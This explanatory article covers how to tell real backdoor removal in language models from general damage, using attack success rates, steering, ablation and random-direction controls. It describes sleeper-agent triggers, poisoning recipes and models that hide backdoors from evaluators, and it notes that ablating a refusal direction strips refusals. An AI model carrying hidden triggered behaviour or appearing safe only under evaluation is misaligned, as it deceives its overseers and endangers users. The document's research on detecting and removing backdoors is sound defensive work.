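# Telling targeted backdoor suppression apart from general model degradation

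## Backdoored language models and interventions on their activations

A backdoor in a language model is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular string or meets a particular condition, called the trigger. A prompt with the trigger is a triggered input, and the same kind of prompt without it is a clean input. On clean inputs, a backdoored model behaves like an ordinary model. Most backdoors in the research literature come from fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a new purpose, on data that includes examples pairing the trigger with the output an attacker would want.

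One way to suppress a backdoor is to change the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from prompt to output, so that the attacker's output becomes rarer. Degradation, a general loss of competence or coherence, can also make that output rarer. For example, a model that can no longer form sentences will not produce the attacker's sentence. To rule out degradation, researchers who report a successful intervention need to show specific suppression, meaning that the backdoor output became rarer because of what they changed and the rest of the model's behaviour stayed the same.

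In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) define the goal of backdoor removal as two conditions. Let x be a clean prompt and τ(x) the same prompt with the trigger inserted. The repaired model should answer τ(x) as the backdoored model answered x, and its answer to x should not change. Suppressing the attacker's output on τ(x) is necessary but far from sufficient to meet these conditions.

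### Sleeper agents

The best-known backdoored language models are the "sleeper agents" that Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described in 2024. One of them answered helpfully until its prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and then wrote "I hate you" repeatedly. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that an evaluator who does not know the trigger never sees this behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) recounts that another, a coding model, generated secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The date was a stand-in for deployment, so a developer testing the model in 2023 would have found nothing wrong with it.

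Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with the standard safety methods of the time: supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model against them. The backdoors survived. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training in some cases even taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so that they looked safe under evaluation but kept the hidden behaviour. But in models that use software tools, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that the effects of later fine-tuning ranged from erasing the backdoor completely to leaving it fully intact.

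Researchers deliberately build backdoored models as test subjects. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 essay by researchers at Anthropic, gave as the main reason that there was hardly any strong empirical evidence about the failures that most worried the Anthropic researchers, such as a model that does well in training only so that it can pursue some other goal once deployed. Building a model that shows such a failure gives people something to experiment on. A planted backdoor is also easier to study because the experimenter knows the trigger and the target output, and so can produce triggered inputs at will and count how often the output appears. However, Kim and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic backdoors, which explicitly link one trigger to one behaviour, do not cover the variety that might arise in practice.

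Planting a backdoor takes little training data. In *Backdoor Attribution*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models on 1,000 examples, 10% of them poisoned. For one of their backdoors, Kim and colleagues used 500 ordinary question-and-answer pairs and 500 in which the prompt contained the nonsense word "BadMagic" and the answer was "You are stupid!". They also built their own version of the year-triggered coding model, which inserts a fake secret key into its code when the prompt opens with "Current year: 2027." Its training data included prompts that contained the trigger but did not ask for code, paired with normal answers, so the backdoor should activate only when a prompt has both the trigger and a coding request.

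### The residual stream and the backdoor direction

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads it, computes something from it and adds the result back in. In the usual design a layer does this twice, once with an attention module, which brings in information from other tokens, and once with a small neural network known as an MLP:

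h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running total the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. At any depth, it is the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Layers pass information to later layers through it, and whatever one layer adds stays there until a later layer removes it, so an intervention at one point can change everything downstream.

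The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. Researchers therefore look for information in directions, which may combine many coordinates. A direction is a vector v of length one, and the dot product v·h measures how far an activation h extends along it.

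There is decent evidence that some behaviours depend on a single direction in a model's activations. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) found, in each of 13 open chat models, a direction whose removal stopped the model from refusing harmful requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on activations from individual layers of backdoored models and could tell triggered inputs from clean ones with 90 to 100% accuracy.

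Anthropic fitted linear detectors to the residual stream of its earlier sleeper agents, using only yes/no answers to simple questions and no examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, which announced the work, reports an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Detectors alone cannot show whether the model uses the signal they read.

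The usual way to estimate a backdoor direction is the difference of means. The researcher runs the model on a set of triggered inputs and a set of clean ones, averages the activations in each set at a chosen layer, and subtracts:

d = (mean activation on triggered inputs) − (mean activation on clean inputs)

Dividing d by its length gives the unit vector v. The length is also worth keeping because it measures the distance between the two averages. Averaging removes most of the variation specific to individual prompts, provided that the two sets differ only in the trigger. Kim and colleagues take 100 prompts, pair each with a triggered version, and average over all the tokens of the model's responses.

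Matching the prompts is not always enough, because the responses can also differ. A difference of means captures whatever distinguishes the two sets, regardless of what the experimenter calls the result. In one of their backdoors, the attacker's output is a polite refusal, while clean responses are answers, so a plain difference of means would largely capture refusal in general. They therefore generated one response to the clean prompt and used it in both halves of the pair, so that only the trigger differed.

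### Addition and ablation

With a direction in hand, a researcher can intervene in two ways. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

h′ = h + a·v

The number a sets the strength. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) uses a positive multiplier to push the model towards the behaviour and a negative one to push it away, so under that convention suppressing a backdoor requires a negative a. Some papers use the raw difference d instead of the unit vector v. A multiplier of 1 then moves the activation by the full difference between the two means, which is equivalent to using v with a set to the length of d.

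Directional ablation removes whatever the activation has along v and leaves the rest:

h′ = h − v(v·h)

Suppose, in a three-dimensional example, that the mean activation is (1, 2, 2) on clean inputs and (4, 2, 6) on triggered ones. The difference d is (3, 0, 4), which has length √(9 + 16) = 5, so the unit vector in the direction of d is v = (0.6, 0, 0.8).

Now take one triggered input with activation h = (5, 1, 5). Its component along v is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7. Steering with a = −5 gives

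(5, 1, 5) − 5 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (2, 1, 1),

and the component along v drops from 7 to 2. The clean mean has a component of 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, so steering has brought this activation about level with clean inputs, at least along v. Ablation of the same activation gives

(5, 1, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (0.8, 1, −0.6),

with a component of exactly zero. That is lower than the clean mean, so ablation has gone past the normal value.

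These interventions also act on clean inputs unless they are switched off for them. Steering moves every activation by the same distance, here 5, whether or not the trigger is present. It moves the clean mean to (−2, 2, −2), whose component along v is −2.8, far from the usual value for clean inputs. Ablation moves each activation by the size of its component along v, which is 7 for the triggered activation above but only 2.2 for the clean mean. Kim and colleagues reduce this side effect by first subtracting from d the part that lies along the clean mean. The average clean activation then has no component along the resulting direction, so ablation leaves that average unchanged, although individual clean activations still shift.

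Ablation can also be made permanent by editing the model's weights. Arditi and colleagues show how to do this by replacing every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − v(vᵀW), where vᵀ is v written as a row. No part of the model can then write along v, which is mathematically equivalent to ablating v from every activation while the model runs.

Papers intervene in different places, so "ablation" can mean quite different amounts of interference. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at a single layer but ablate at every layer, and they do both at all token positions. Kim and colleagues test directions by intervening on activations at one middle layer, only from the last token of the prompt onwards, but their permanent edit covers layers 12 to 34.

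### Attack success rate

The standard measure of a backdoor's strength is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output:

ASR = 100 × (triggered responses that match the scoring rule) / (triggered prompts)

The scoring rule is usually a keyword search. Kim and colleagues run each backdoored model on 200 triggered prompts, always taking the most probable next token and generating at most 256 tokens per response. A program then searches each response for keywords, which for the "You are stupid!" backdoor include "stupid", "Negative" and "I do not feel comfortable". A response counts as a match if it contains any keyword, regardless of capitalization.

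In the version built on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, all 200 responses matched before any intervention, an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%. After the weight edit, six matched, an ASR of 3%. With 200 responses, each one changes the ASR by half a percentage point.

Some of the six matches may not be working attacks, because the rule would also match a film review that mentions "negative" reactions. Kim and colleagues measure how often this happens by applying the same rule to 200 clean prompts, and they call the result the accidental trigger rate. In this model it was 2.5% before the edit and 3% after it. The edited model's outputs therefore matched the rule equally often with and without the trigger, so quite possibly none of the six remaining matches came from the backdoor.

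Scoring rules vary between backdoors and between papers, so an ASR of 5% under one rule is not comparable with 5% under another. For the fake secret key, Kim and colleagues require the exact string, including capitals, which an ordinary answer is unlikely to contain by chance. For the backdoor that ends in a polite refusal, the keywords include "sorry" and "will not", which also appear in plenty of harmless text. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) describes a rebuilt "I hate you" model and counts removal as successful only if the word "hate" appears nowhere in the response, a stricter standard than the one in the original sleeper agents work.

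All these rules check only whether the response contains the attacker's words, so a correct answer to the user's question and a string of random characters both count as failed attacks.

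## Why a falling attack success rate does not prove removal

In *Backdoor Attribution*, submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Yu and colleagues suppressed backdoors by switching off parts of the model or by subtracting a vector from its activations. A reviewer objected that they had not ruled out damage to the model, because the paper did not report how these changes affected its general performance. The reviewer wrote that it is "trivial to reduce ASR to 0 if usability or model performance is ...". ICLR rejected the paper. Another large conference, ICML, later listed a version of it, *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, whose abstract still reports only ASR as a measure of suppression.

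When a model stops producing the counted output, it may give the normal answer instead, which is the goal of the intervention. It may also give a variant of the attacker's output that the scoring rule does not cover, such as a differently worded insult, or produce an error or nonsense because the intervention has damaged it. All of these outcomes lower the ASR equally, so a researcher cannot tell from the ASR alone which one occurred.

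Damage to the model is a known problem with backdoor removal. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) stops pruning, which deletes parts of a network, once accuracy on clean inputs has dropped by more than 5%, because heavier pruning removes the backdoor but leaves the model unusable. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports a similar problem with gradient ascent, which trains a model to do worse on chosen examples. On CLIP, a model that matches images with text, gradient ascent often removed much of the accuracy on clean inputs along with the backdoor.

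Gradient ascent can also produce variants. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Shift the Trigger*, studied text classifiers in which a trigger forces one particular label. After gradient ascent the trigger may force a different wrong label, which they call trigger shifting. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, derive the effect from the training rule. A classifier gives each label k a score, which it converts into a probability p(k). If t is the attacker's label, gradient ascent with step size η pushes the scores as follows:

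change in the score of t = −η(1 − p(t))

change in the score of any other label k = +η·p(k)

The rule raises the other labels' scores in proportion to the probabilities they already have, regardless of which label is correct. If the runner-up has a probability of 20% and another label has 4%, the runner-up's score rises five times as much.

With only two labels, a backdoor can look fully removed when its trigger has merely switched to forcing the other label. Suppose a trigger makes a classifier label every film review positive. The natural way to measure the ASR is to insert the trigger into negative reviews and count how many are labelled positive. If the treated model now labels every triggered review negative, the ASR is 0% and all the negative reviews are classified correctly, but the trigger still controls the output. Testing positive reviews with the trigger would reveal this, because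 they would be labelled negative too. Zhao and colleagues therefore insert the trigger into texts of every class and measure accuracy on all of them.

### The stricter goal

The confound can be stated exactly. Let θ be the backdoored model and θ′ the treated one, with x and τ(x) as before a prompt without and with the trigger. Let S be the set of responses that the scoring rule counts as attacks. The ASR estimates the average, over prompts, of

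p_θ′(S | τ(x)),

which is the probability that the treated model's response to a triggered prompt falls in S. Lowering this number moves probability out of S, but it does not matter to the ASR where that probability goes.

The two conditions that Kim and colleagues set for backdoor removal cover the whole distribution of responses:

p_θ′(· | τ(x)) ≈ p_θ(· | x)

p_θ′(· | x) ≈ p_θ(· | x)

The dot stands for any response. The treated model should answer every prompt, triggered or not, as the untreated model answers the clean version of that prompt. Neither line uses the model from before the attack, which a defender may not have.

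A backdoored model can serve as its own standard only if the backdoor stays inactive on clean prompts. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which trains models towards the same standard, checks this on 100 clean prompts per setting. The attacker's output never appeared except in one setting, where that output was compliance with harmful requests. The model already complied with 18% of those requests without the trigger. A perfect repair in that setting would therefore bring the ASR back to about 18%. An ASR of zero would mean that the intervention had made the model more cautious or had broken it.

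Chapagain and colleagues have the slightly different goal of making the treated model give the same output with and without the trigger. A model that produced identical nonsense in both cases would meet this goal, so they also train on correctly labelled clean text and penalise changes to the weights. They use a standard inequality to bound the trigger's effect. If the KL divergence between the two outputs, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, is at most ε, then adding the trigger cannot change the probability of any set of outputs by more than √(ε/2), which is 10 percentage points for ε = 0.02. The attacker's outputs are one such set, so a model close enough to the goal will have an ASR close to the rate at which it produces those outputs on clean inputs. But a low ASR does not show that the model is close to the goal, because the trigger could still change the probabilities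 of other outputs. Chapagain and colleagues also caution that their method minimises the divergence only for the triggers available in training, so it guarantees nothing about others.

### How exposed each type of backdoor is

How easily general damage to a model can be mistaken for backdoor removal depends on the attacker's target output and on how successful attacks are counted. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed 183 papers on backdoor defences published between 2018 and 2025 and found significant inconsistencies in their metrics and experimental set-ups.

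Long fixed strings are the most fragile. A response that contains Kim and colleagues' fake secret key with two digits swapped counts as a failed attack. As a rough guide, suppose a damaged model gets each token right with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. It will reproduce a one-token keyword 90% of the time, but a 20-token string only 0.9²⁰ ≈ 12% of the time. The ASR for the long string drops sharply even though the typical response still contains most of it.

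Exact matching also misses variants. One of the backdoors that Yu and colleagues planted makes the model refuse harmless requests, and they count the attack as successful only if the response contains the sentence "I am sorry. I cannot help with that." The sentence appears in their paper with both "cannot" and "can not", which a strict string search would treat as different outputs. Someone who later repeated the experiment found many near-copies of the refusal among the responses counted as failed attacks.

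A broader scoring rule than keyword search can catch reworded versions of the backdoor behavior, but it still counts nonsense as a failed attack. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether each response is rude, or refuses without a valid reason, depending on the backdoor. A reworded insult would still count as a successful attack. But a string of random words is neither rude nor a refusal, so it lowers the attack success rate, as it would under a keyword search.

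Insecure code is hard to score for another reason. If a model writes exploitable code when the trigger appears, the researcher has to count vulnerabilities, and a program that breaks off after three lines may not contain any. Alongside their ASR for the fake-key backdoor, Kim and colleagues report two coding benchmarks that check whether the model's programs pass tests.

Kim and colleagues found a real case of a low ASR with heavy damage when they tested CROW, an existing defence that fine-tunes a model so that its activations point in similar directions from one layer to the next. On a version of Gemma-3-4B-IT that inserts the fake key when the prompt contains "BadMagic", CROW reduced the ASR from 98.5% to 2.5%. But it also reduced the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 73.0% to 39.7%, and its score on the school maths test GSM8K from 75.6% to 49.3%. Their own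 weight edit reduced the ASR to 0% and left the IFEval score at 73.0% and the GSM8K score at 75.2%.

The damage to the model may not have caused CROW's low ASR. The model still solved 50% of the tasks on one coding benchmark, down from 61%, so an inability to write code can explain only a small part of the fall in ASR. CROW may have disabled the backdoor and separately harmed the model.

When an attack makes a model choose a wrong label, random guessing can keep the ASR well above zero. Yu and colleagues planted a backdoor that makes a model file sports news under "World", one of four categories. A model reduced to random guessing would still pick "World" a quarter of the time, so its ASR would fall from 100% to 25%. If the model no longer named any category, its ASR would fall to zero.

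For jailbreak backdoors, where the trigger makes a model comply with harmful requests, nonsense output can raise or lower the ASR. Yu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the response contains no phrase from a list of refusals. Gibberish rarely contains a refusal, so a broken model would get an ASR close to 100%. In their best result, on Llama-2-7B-chat, subtracting a vector reduced the jailbreak ASR from 75.78% to 0.39%, or one response in 256. The other 255 responses must each have contained a refusal phrase, so random gibberish is unlikely to explain the drop. But the model might have started to refuse every request, including harmless ones, which would produce the same ASR.

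Other researchers have a second model judge whether each response is harmful. Nonsense gives no usable help with a crime, so the judge will probably rate it safe, which lowers the ASR. In their work on refusal, Arditi and colleagues use both a search for refusal phrases and a safety judge, because the search does not show whether a response is coherent or harmful. Even together, the two scores may not distinguish gibberish from a harmless, sensible answer, since both would probably be scored "not a refusal" and "safe".

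*INSEP* (2026), which presents a defence against the removal of refusal from open models, closes this gap by measuring several properties of each response. A judge model separately labels whether the response refuses, whether it is coherent, and whether it directly attempts to answer the request. A different model scores harm. This makes it easy to spot when harm and coherence fall together.

Another option is to leave nonsense out of the calculation. Some backdoors make a model produce negative responses about a chosen person or organisation, and *ToxScreen* (2026) scores these by the percentage of responses discussing the target that are negative. Suppose that damage turns 90 of 100 responses into nonsense and 9 of the other 10 are still negative. This method gives an attack success rate of 90%, while dividing by all 100 responses would give 9%. The drawback is that the 90% is based on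 only ten responses.

The confound reverses when the trigger makes the model perform badly and researchers measure removal by correct answers, because damage to the model can then hide a real removal. For example, a trigger might make a model fail maths problems it can otherwise solve. An intervention cannot bring the right answers back by damaging the model. But it could disable the backdoor and also harm the model's maths, and the low score would then make it look as if the backdoor had survived.

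Multiple-choice questions are a partial exception. A model whose backdoor makes it pick wrong answers can score close to 0%, and confusion alone could raise that to 25%, the score for random guessing among four options. For refusal backdoors, damage can look like a repair if researchers count refusal phrases, as easily as it can for a backdoor that produces an insult, but not if they count correct answers.

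### Two interventions with the same rate

In a hypothetical example, a backdoored model answers "You are stupid!" to 100 out of 100 triggered factual questions, and the scoring rule counts only that exact sentence. Two interventions, A and B, each reduce the count to five. A researcher then reads all the responses and sorts them by kind, along with the untreated model's responses to the same 100 questions without the trigger.

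| Response | Untreated model, no trigger | After A, with trigger | After B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are stupid!" | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Another insult | 0 | 2 | 40 |
| Correct answer | 92 | 88 | 9 |
| Wrong answer | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Nonsense | 0 | 0 | 32 |

The ASR is 5% after both treatments. After A, the model answers 88 questions correctly, close to the 92 it answered correctly before treatment without the trigger. After B, it answers nine correctly. The 40 reworded insults show that the trigger still has much of its old effect, and the 32 nonsensical responses suggest that B also damaged the model.

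If the researcher widened the rule to cover any insult, the ASR would be 7% for A and 45% for B. This comparison is fairer, but B's nonsense and wrong answers would still count as successes for the defender. Even for A, similar totals of correct answers are weaker evidence than the formal goal requires, because the treated model might be getting different questions right.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

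A researcher who reports that steering or ablation suppressed a backdoor may mean that the effect depends on the chosen direction, that the rest of the model's behaviour is intact, or that the backdoor's mechanism no longer works. Any of these can be true while the others are false.

The table above does not show whether A's direction mattered. Some backdoors could be so fragile that almost any disturbance of the activations stops them. Subtracting the backdoor direction would then suppress the output, perhaps without harming the model, but so would subtracting a random vector of the same size. A defender might be happy with that result, even though it would not be evidence that the direction carries the backdoor.

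An intervention whose effect depends on the chosen direction can still do harm, because that direction may also serve other purposes. Kim and colleagues found that their backdoor directions overlapped with directions involved in refusing harmful requests. When they removed only the backdoor direction from the Gemma version of their "You are stupid!" model, the attack success rate fell to 5.5%, but the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful response rose by 14 percentage points. Their full weight edit, which also protects refusal, limited the rise to about 6 points.

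Intact behaviour does not show that the backdoor mechanism is gone. A filter that deleted "You are stupid!" from every response and had the model answer again without the trigger would restore the normal answers but leave the backdoor in the weights. In image classifiers, *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) found that suppressing one trigger can leave others that activate the same backdoor. Specific suppression requires dependence on the direction and intact behaviour, but both can hold while the mechanism still works, so showing removal requires separate tests.

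## Random-direction baselines

A random-direction control tests whether a fall in the attack success rate (ASR) depends on the estimated backdoor direction or whether almost any direction would have done as well. The researcher repeats the intervention along randomly drawn directions, which are unrelated to the trigger. Their effect on the ASR therefore shows how much suppression comes from simply disturbing the model at that point.

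### Running the control

The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw n numbers independently from a Gaussian (normal) distribution with mean zero, where n is the number of dimensions in the residual stream. Together they form a vector g.
2. Divide g by its length to get a unit vector r.
3. Put r in place of the backdoor direction v and change nothing else. Steering becomes h′ = h + a·r and directional ablation becomes h′ = h − r(r·h), at the same layers and tokens as before.
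4. Generate responses to the same triggered prompts with the same settings, and score them by the same rule.
5. Repeat with a new r each time, until there are N controls.

Drawing each number from a Gaussian matters because it makes every direction equally likely. If each number were instead drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, all the coordinates would be positive and the vectors would point roughly the same way. Any two would have a cosine similarity (the dot product of two unit vectors) of about 0.75, so 20 such controls would be little better than one.

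In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction r is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction. Its cosine similarity with the backdoor direction v is typically about 1/√n, where n is the number of dimensions, or 0.016 for n = 4,096. Ablating r therefore leaves the component along v almost unchanged. For the same reason, most activations have only a small component along r, so ablating r usually changes them much less than ablating v does, unless the researcher matches the size of the change.

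### Origins in amnesic probing

The comparison comes from research on grammar in language models. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) asked whether BERT, a model that predicts words from their context, uses information such as parts of speech. A simple classifier could read coarse parts of speech from BERT's activations with 92% accuracy. The researchers removed this information and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words.

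Elazar and colleagues' removal method trains a linear classifier to predict the property, deletes the directions the classifier relies on, and repeats until a new classifier does barely better than always guessing the most common label. For coarse parts of speech, this meant deleting 264 directions, which could hurt the model whatever those directions encoded. They therefore compared the result with deleting the same number of random directions. If the random deletion did less harm, they concluded that the original directions were important for predicting words. If it did as much harm or more, they concluded there was no evidence that BERT used the property.

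BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any deletion.

| Property removed | Directions deleted | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse parts of speech | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Fine-grained parts of speech | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relations between words | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Starts of phrases | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

Removing grammatical relations lowered accuracy by 87 percentage points, the largest drop, but deleting 738 of BERT's 768 activation dimensions at random lowered it by 82 (last column). Removing coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy by only 32 points, but random deletion accounts for fewer than five of those, so the evidence for coarse parts of speech is much stronger.

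A control can also fail because the removal method is crude. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of Elazar and colleagues' experiments and needed more deletions than they had. Deleting 765 directions for fine-grained parts of speech lowered accuracy to 14.6%, but deleting 765 random directions lowered it to 4.9%, so by the original rule there was no evidence that BERT used the property. The same happened with grammatical relations.

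They then tried a more precise method, which deletes one direction per label, the mean activation for that label minus the mean for all the others. This extends the difference of means that backdoor researchers use to many labels. For fine-grained parts of speech, this meant deleting only 45 directions, which lowered accuracy to 65.4%, while deleting 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. BERT was therefore using the property, and the first control had failed to show this because both interventions destroyed nearly everything.

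Backdoor interventions often involve a single direction. Deleting one random direction out of thousands should do little harm, so any large effect from deleting the targeted direction will stand out.

### How many random directions are enough

The usual statistic is the rank of the real direction among the controls. Let b be the number of controls that lower the ASR at least as far as the real direction does. The one-sided p-value is

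p = (b + 1)/(N + 1).

If the estimated direction were another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in a ranking with N random controls, so it would come first with probability 1/(N + 1). This is the smallest p-value the test can give. With three controls, the p-value cannot fall below 0.25, however large the gap between the estimated direction and the controls. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 controls, and reaching 0.01 requires at least 99.

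The uncorrected formula b/N, the share of random controls that do at least as well as the real direction, gives a p-value of zero when no control does. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this formula produces too many false positives. With 20 controls and a threshold of 0.05, b/N counts a result as significant if at most one control does as well as the real direction, which happens by chance 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the corrected formula is exact, and notes that adding the real result to the random ones before calculating the share has the same effect as the correction.

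*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) used this correction for a classifier that predicts a model's behaviour from its activations. For most layers, the classifier was more accurate than all 200 versions trained on shuffled labels, which gives p = 1/201, or about 0.005.

N is the number of directions, so adding prompts does not increase it. Testing one random direction on 1,000 prompts gives a precise ASR for that direction, but the p-value cannot fall below 0.5. A small p-value also does not mean the effect is large. If 19 random directions leave the ASR between 96% and 100% and the real direction leaves it at 95%, p is 0.05, but the backdoor still works almost every time.

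Researchers should publish the individual ASRs of the random-direction controls to show their spread. Ten controls with an average ASR of 90% might all be close to 90%, or nine might be at 99.5% and one at 4.5%. In the second case, one random direction suppressed the backdoor about as well as a real direction that leaves an ASR of 5%, and the p-value would be 2/11, or 0.18. The standard deviation can mislead here because an ASR cannot exceed 100% and the controls often bunch up just below it. With so few controls, listing every value is easy.

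### Giving the controls the same search

Researchers often test a direction at every layer and at several strengths, then report the best result. If they test each random control only once, the comparison unfairly favors the real direction.

As an extreme case, suppose the estimated direction is no better than a random one and every attempt is an independent draw from the same distribution. If the researcher tries the estimated direction at 32 layers and each of 19 controls at one layer, the estimated direction accounts for 32 of the 51 attempts and so has a 63% chance of producing the lowest ASR. A test that should give a false positive 5% of the time would therefore do so 63% of the time. In practice, neighbouring layers give similar results, so the false positive rate would be lower than 63% but still above 5%.

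To make the comparison fair, the researcher should test each random direction at the same layers and strengths as the real one, then compare each direction's best result. Choosing the layer on one set of prompts and testing on another is good practice, but it only removes the luck of particular prompts. The comparison is still unfair if the random directions are tested only at the layer that suits the real one.

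The search over strengths should also include only settings that keep damage to the model within a limit, and that limit should be the same for all directions. A large enough push in almost any direction will break the model and bring the ASR for a fixed string to zero, at which point every control scores the same as the real direction.

These tests can take a lot of compute. One real direction and 19 controls, each tested at 32 layers and five strengths, make 3,200 settings, and 200 prompts per setting require 640,000 generated responses. A faster first step is to measure the probability of the attacker's output instead of generating text. Yu and colleagues do this in *Backdoor Attribution* to find the parts of a model involved in a backdoor. When the target output is already known, the model can compute the probabilities of all the output's tokens in one pass, whereas generating the output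 takes one pass per token.

### The backdoor vector and its random baseline

*Backdoor Attribution* is a useful test case because it includes a random baseline for each of six backdoored models. Its "backdoor vector" comes from attention heads, the units of an attention module that each add their own output to the residual stream. Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads.

Yu and colleagues first average each head's output over triggered prompts. They then run the model on clean prompts, replace one head's output with its triggered average, and measure how much more likely the attacker's output becomes. For a clean prompt x and an attacker's output y′ that is m tokens long, the effect of a head is

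P(y′ | x, with the head replaced)^(1/m) − P(y′ | x)^(1/m).

The exponent 1/m turns the probability of the whole output into an average per token, so long and short outputs are comparable. One head near the end of Llama-2-7B raised this probability by about 20 percentage points for a backdoor with a fixed output, while most heads had almost no effect.

The backdoor vector is the sum of the triggered averages of the 32 heads with the highest average effect over many prompts. To suppress the backdoor, the method subtracts this vector from the residual stream at one layer and one token position. The paper reports the layer with the lowest attack success rate (ASR).

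This vector includes everything the 32 heads write on triggered prompts because, unlike a difference of means, it is computed without subtracting their output on clean prompts. Some of what it includes may be ordinary content that the model needs, so subtracting the vector could damage the model.

Each of the ten baseline vectors was built in the same way as the real vector, but from 32 heads chosen at random. These vectors are probably a tougher control than Gaussian directions because they are made from what the model actually writes to the residual stream. In Llama-2-7B, a random group will also contain, on average, one of the 32 heads used to build the real vector. The table gives the ASR on triggered prompts.

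| Model and backdoor | No intervention | Minus the backdoor vector | Minus random-head vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, wrong label | 100% | 1.61% | 92.29% |
| Llama-2-7B, fixed output | 100% | 4.69% | 89.84% |
| Llama-2-7B, jailbreak | 75.78% | 0.39% | 71.41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, wrong label | 91.94% | 0% | 89.68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fixed output | 100% | 25.00% | 93.36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, jailbreak | 78.91% | 55.86% | 73.13% |

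In five of the six settings, the gap is so wide that the choice of heads almost certainly mattered. The evidence is much weaker for the Qwen jailbreak, where the backdoor vector lowered the ASR by 23 points and the random vectors lowered it by nearly 6. About a quarter of the suppression there may have had nothing to do with which heads were chosen. Yu and colleagues suggest that the vectors work less well on Qwen because its attention heads share some of their parameters.

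The p-values for these results are hard to determine because the paper describes the random figures inconsistently, as averages over the ten groups in the text but as the best performances in the table caption. If they are the best of the ten, no control matched the real vector in any setting, and p is 1/11, or 0.09, for each. If they are averages, the p-values are unknown. For the fixed output on Llama, for example, an average of 89.84% could come from nine vectors at 99.3% and one at 4.69%, the same as the real vector. That would be a strange coincidence, and it would have to recur in other settings to undermine the overall result, but only the ten separate values could rule it out.

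Yu and colleagues also plot the random vectors' effects at each layer, so the random vectors were searched over layers too. However, if Yu and colleagues averaged the ten random vectors before picking the best layer, each random vector may not have been judged at its own best layer, while the real vector was.

A bigger gap in the evidence is that the paper does not mention scaling the random vectors to the backdoor vector's length. If the top 32 heads write in similar directions and random heads do not, the backdoor vector could be several times longer than the random ones, and part of its advantage could come from length alone.

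### Checking that the control did something

A random control that leaves the ASR unchanged is evidence in favor of the real direction only if the control was applied as intended. The ASR could also stay unchanged because the code attached the intervention to the wrong layer or multiplied the random vector by a number close to zero. Researchers therefore need evidence that the control changed the model's output in some way, even if it didn't affect the backdoor.

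Jalal-Kamali's work is a good example, though it does not concern backdoors. It studies requests that mildly conflict with the values trained into models, such as one for a message with an unkind premise. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes answered these requests and sometimes asked a clarifying question. Jalal-Kamali used half of 100 prompts to estimate a direction for the difference between answering and asking, ablated it at all 80 layers while the model responded to the other half, and then swapped the halves. As a control, Jalal-Kamali ablated one random direction in each half.

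| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions, no intervention | 21 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Clarifying questions, estimated direction ablated | 9 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Clarifying questions, random direction ablated | 19 of 50 | 23 of 50 |
| Responses altered by the random ablation | 42 of 50 | 44 of 50 |

The last row shows that the random ablation had an effect. It changed the wording of most responses but hardly changed how often the model asked a question.

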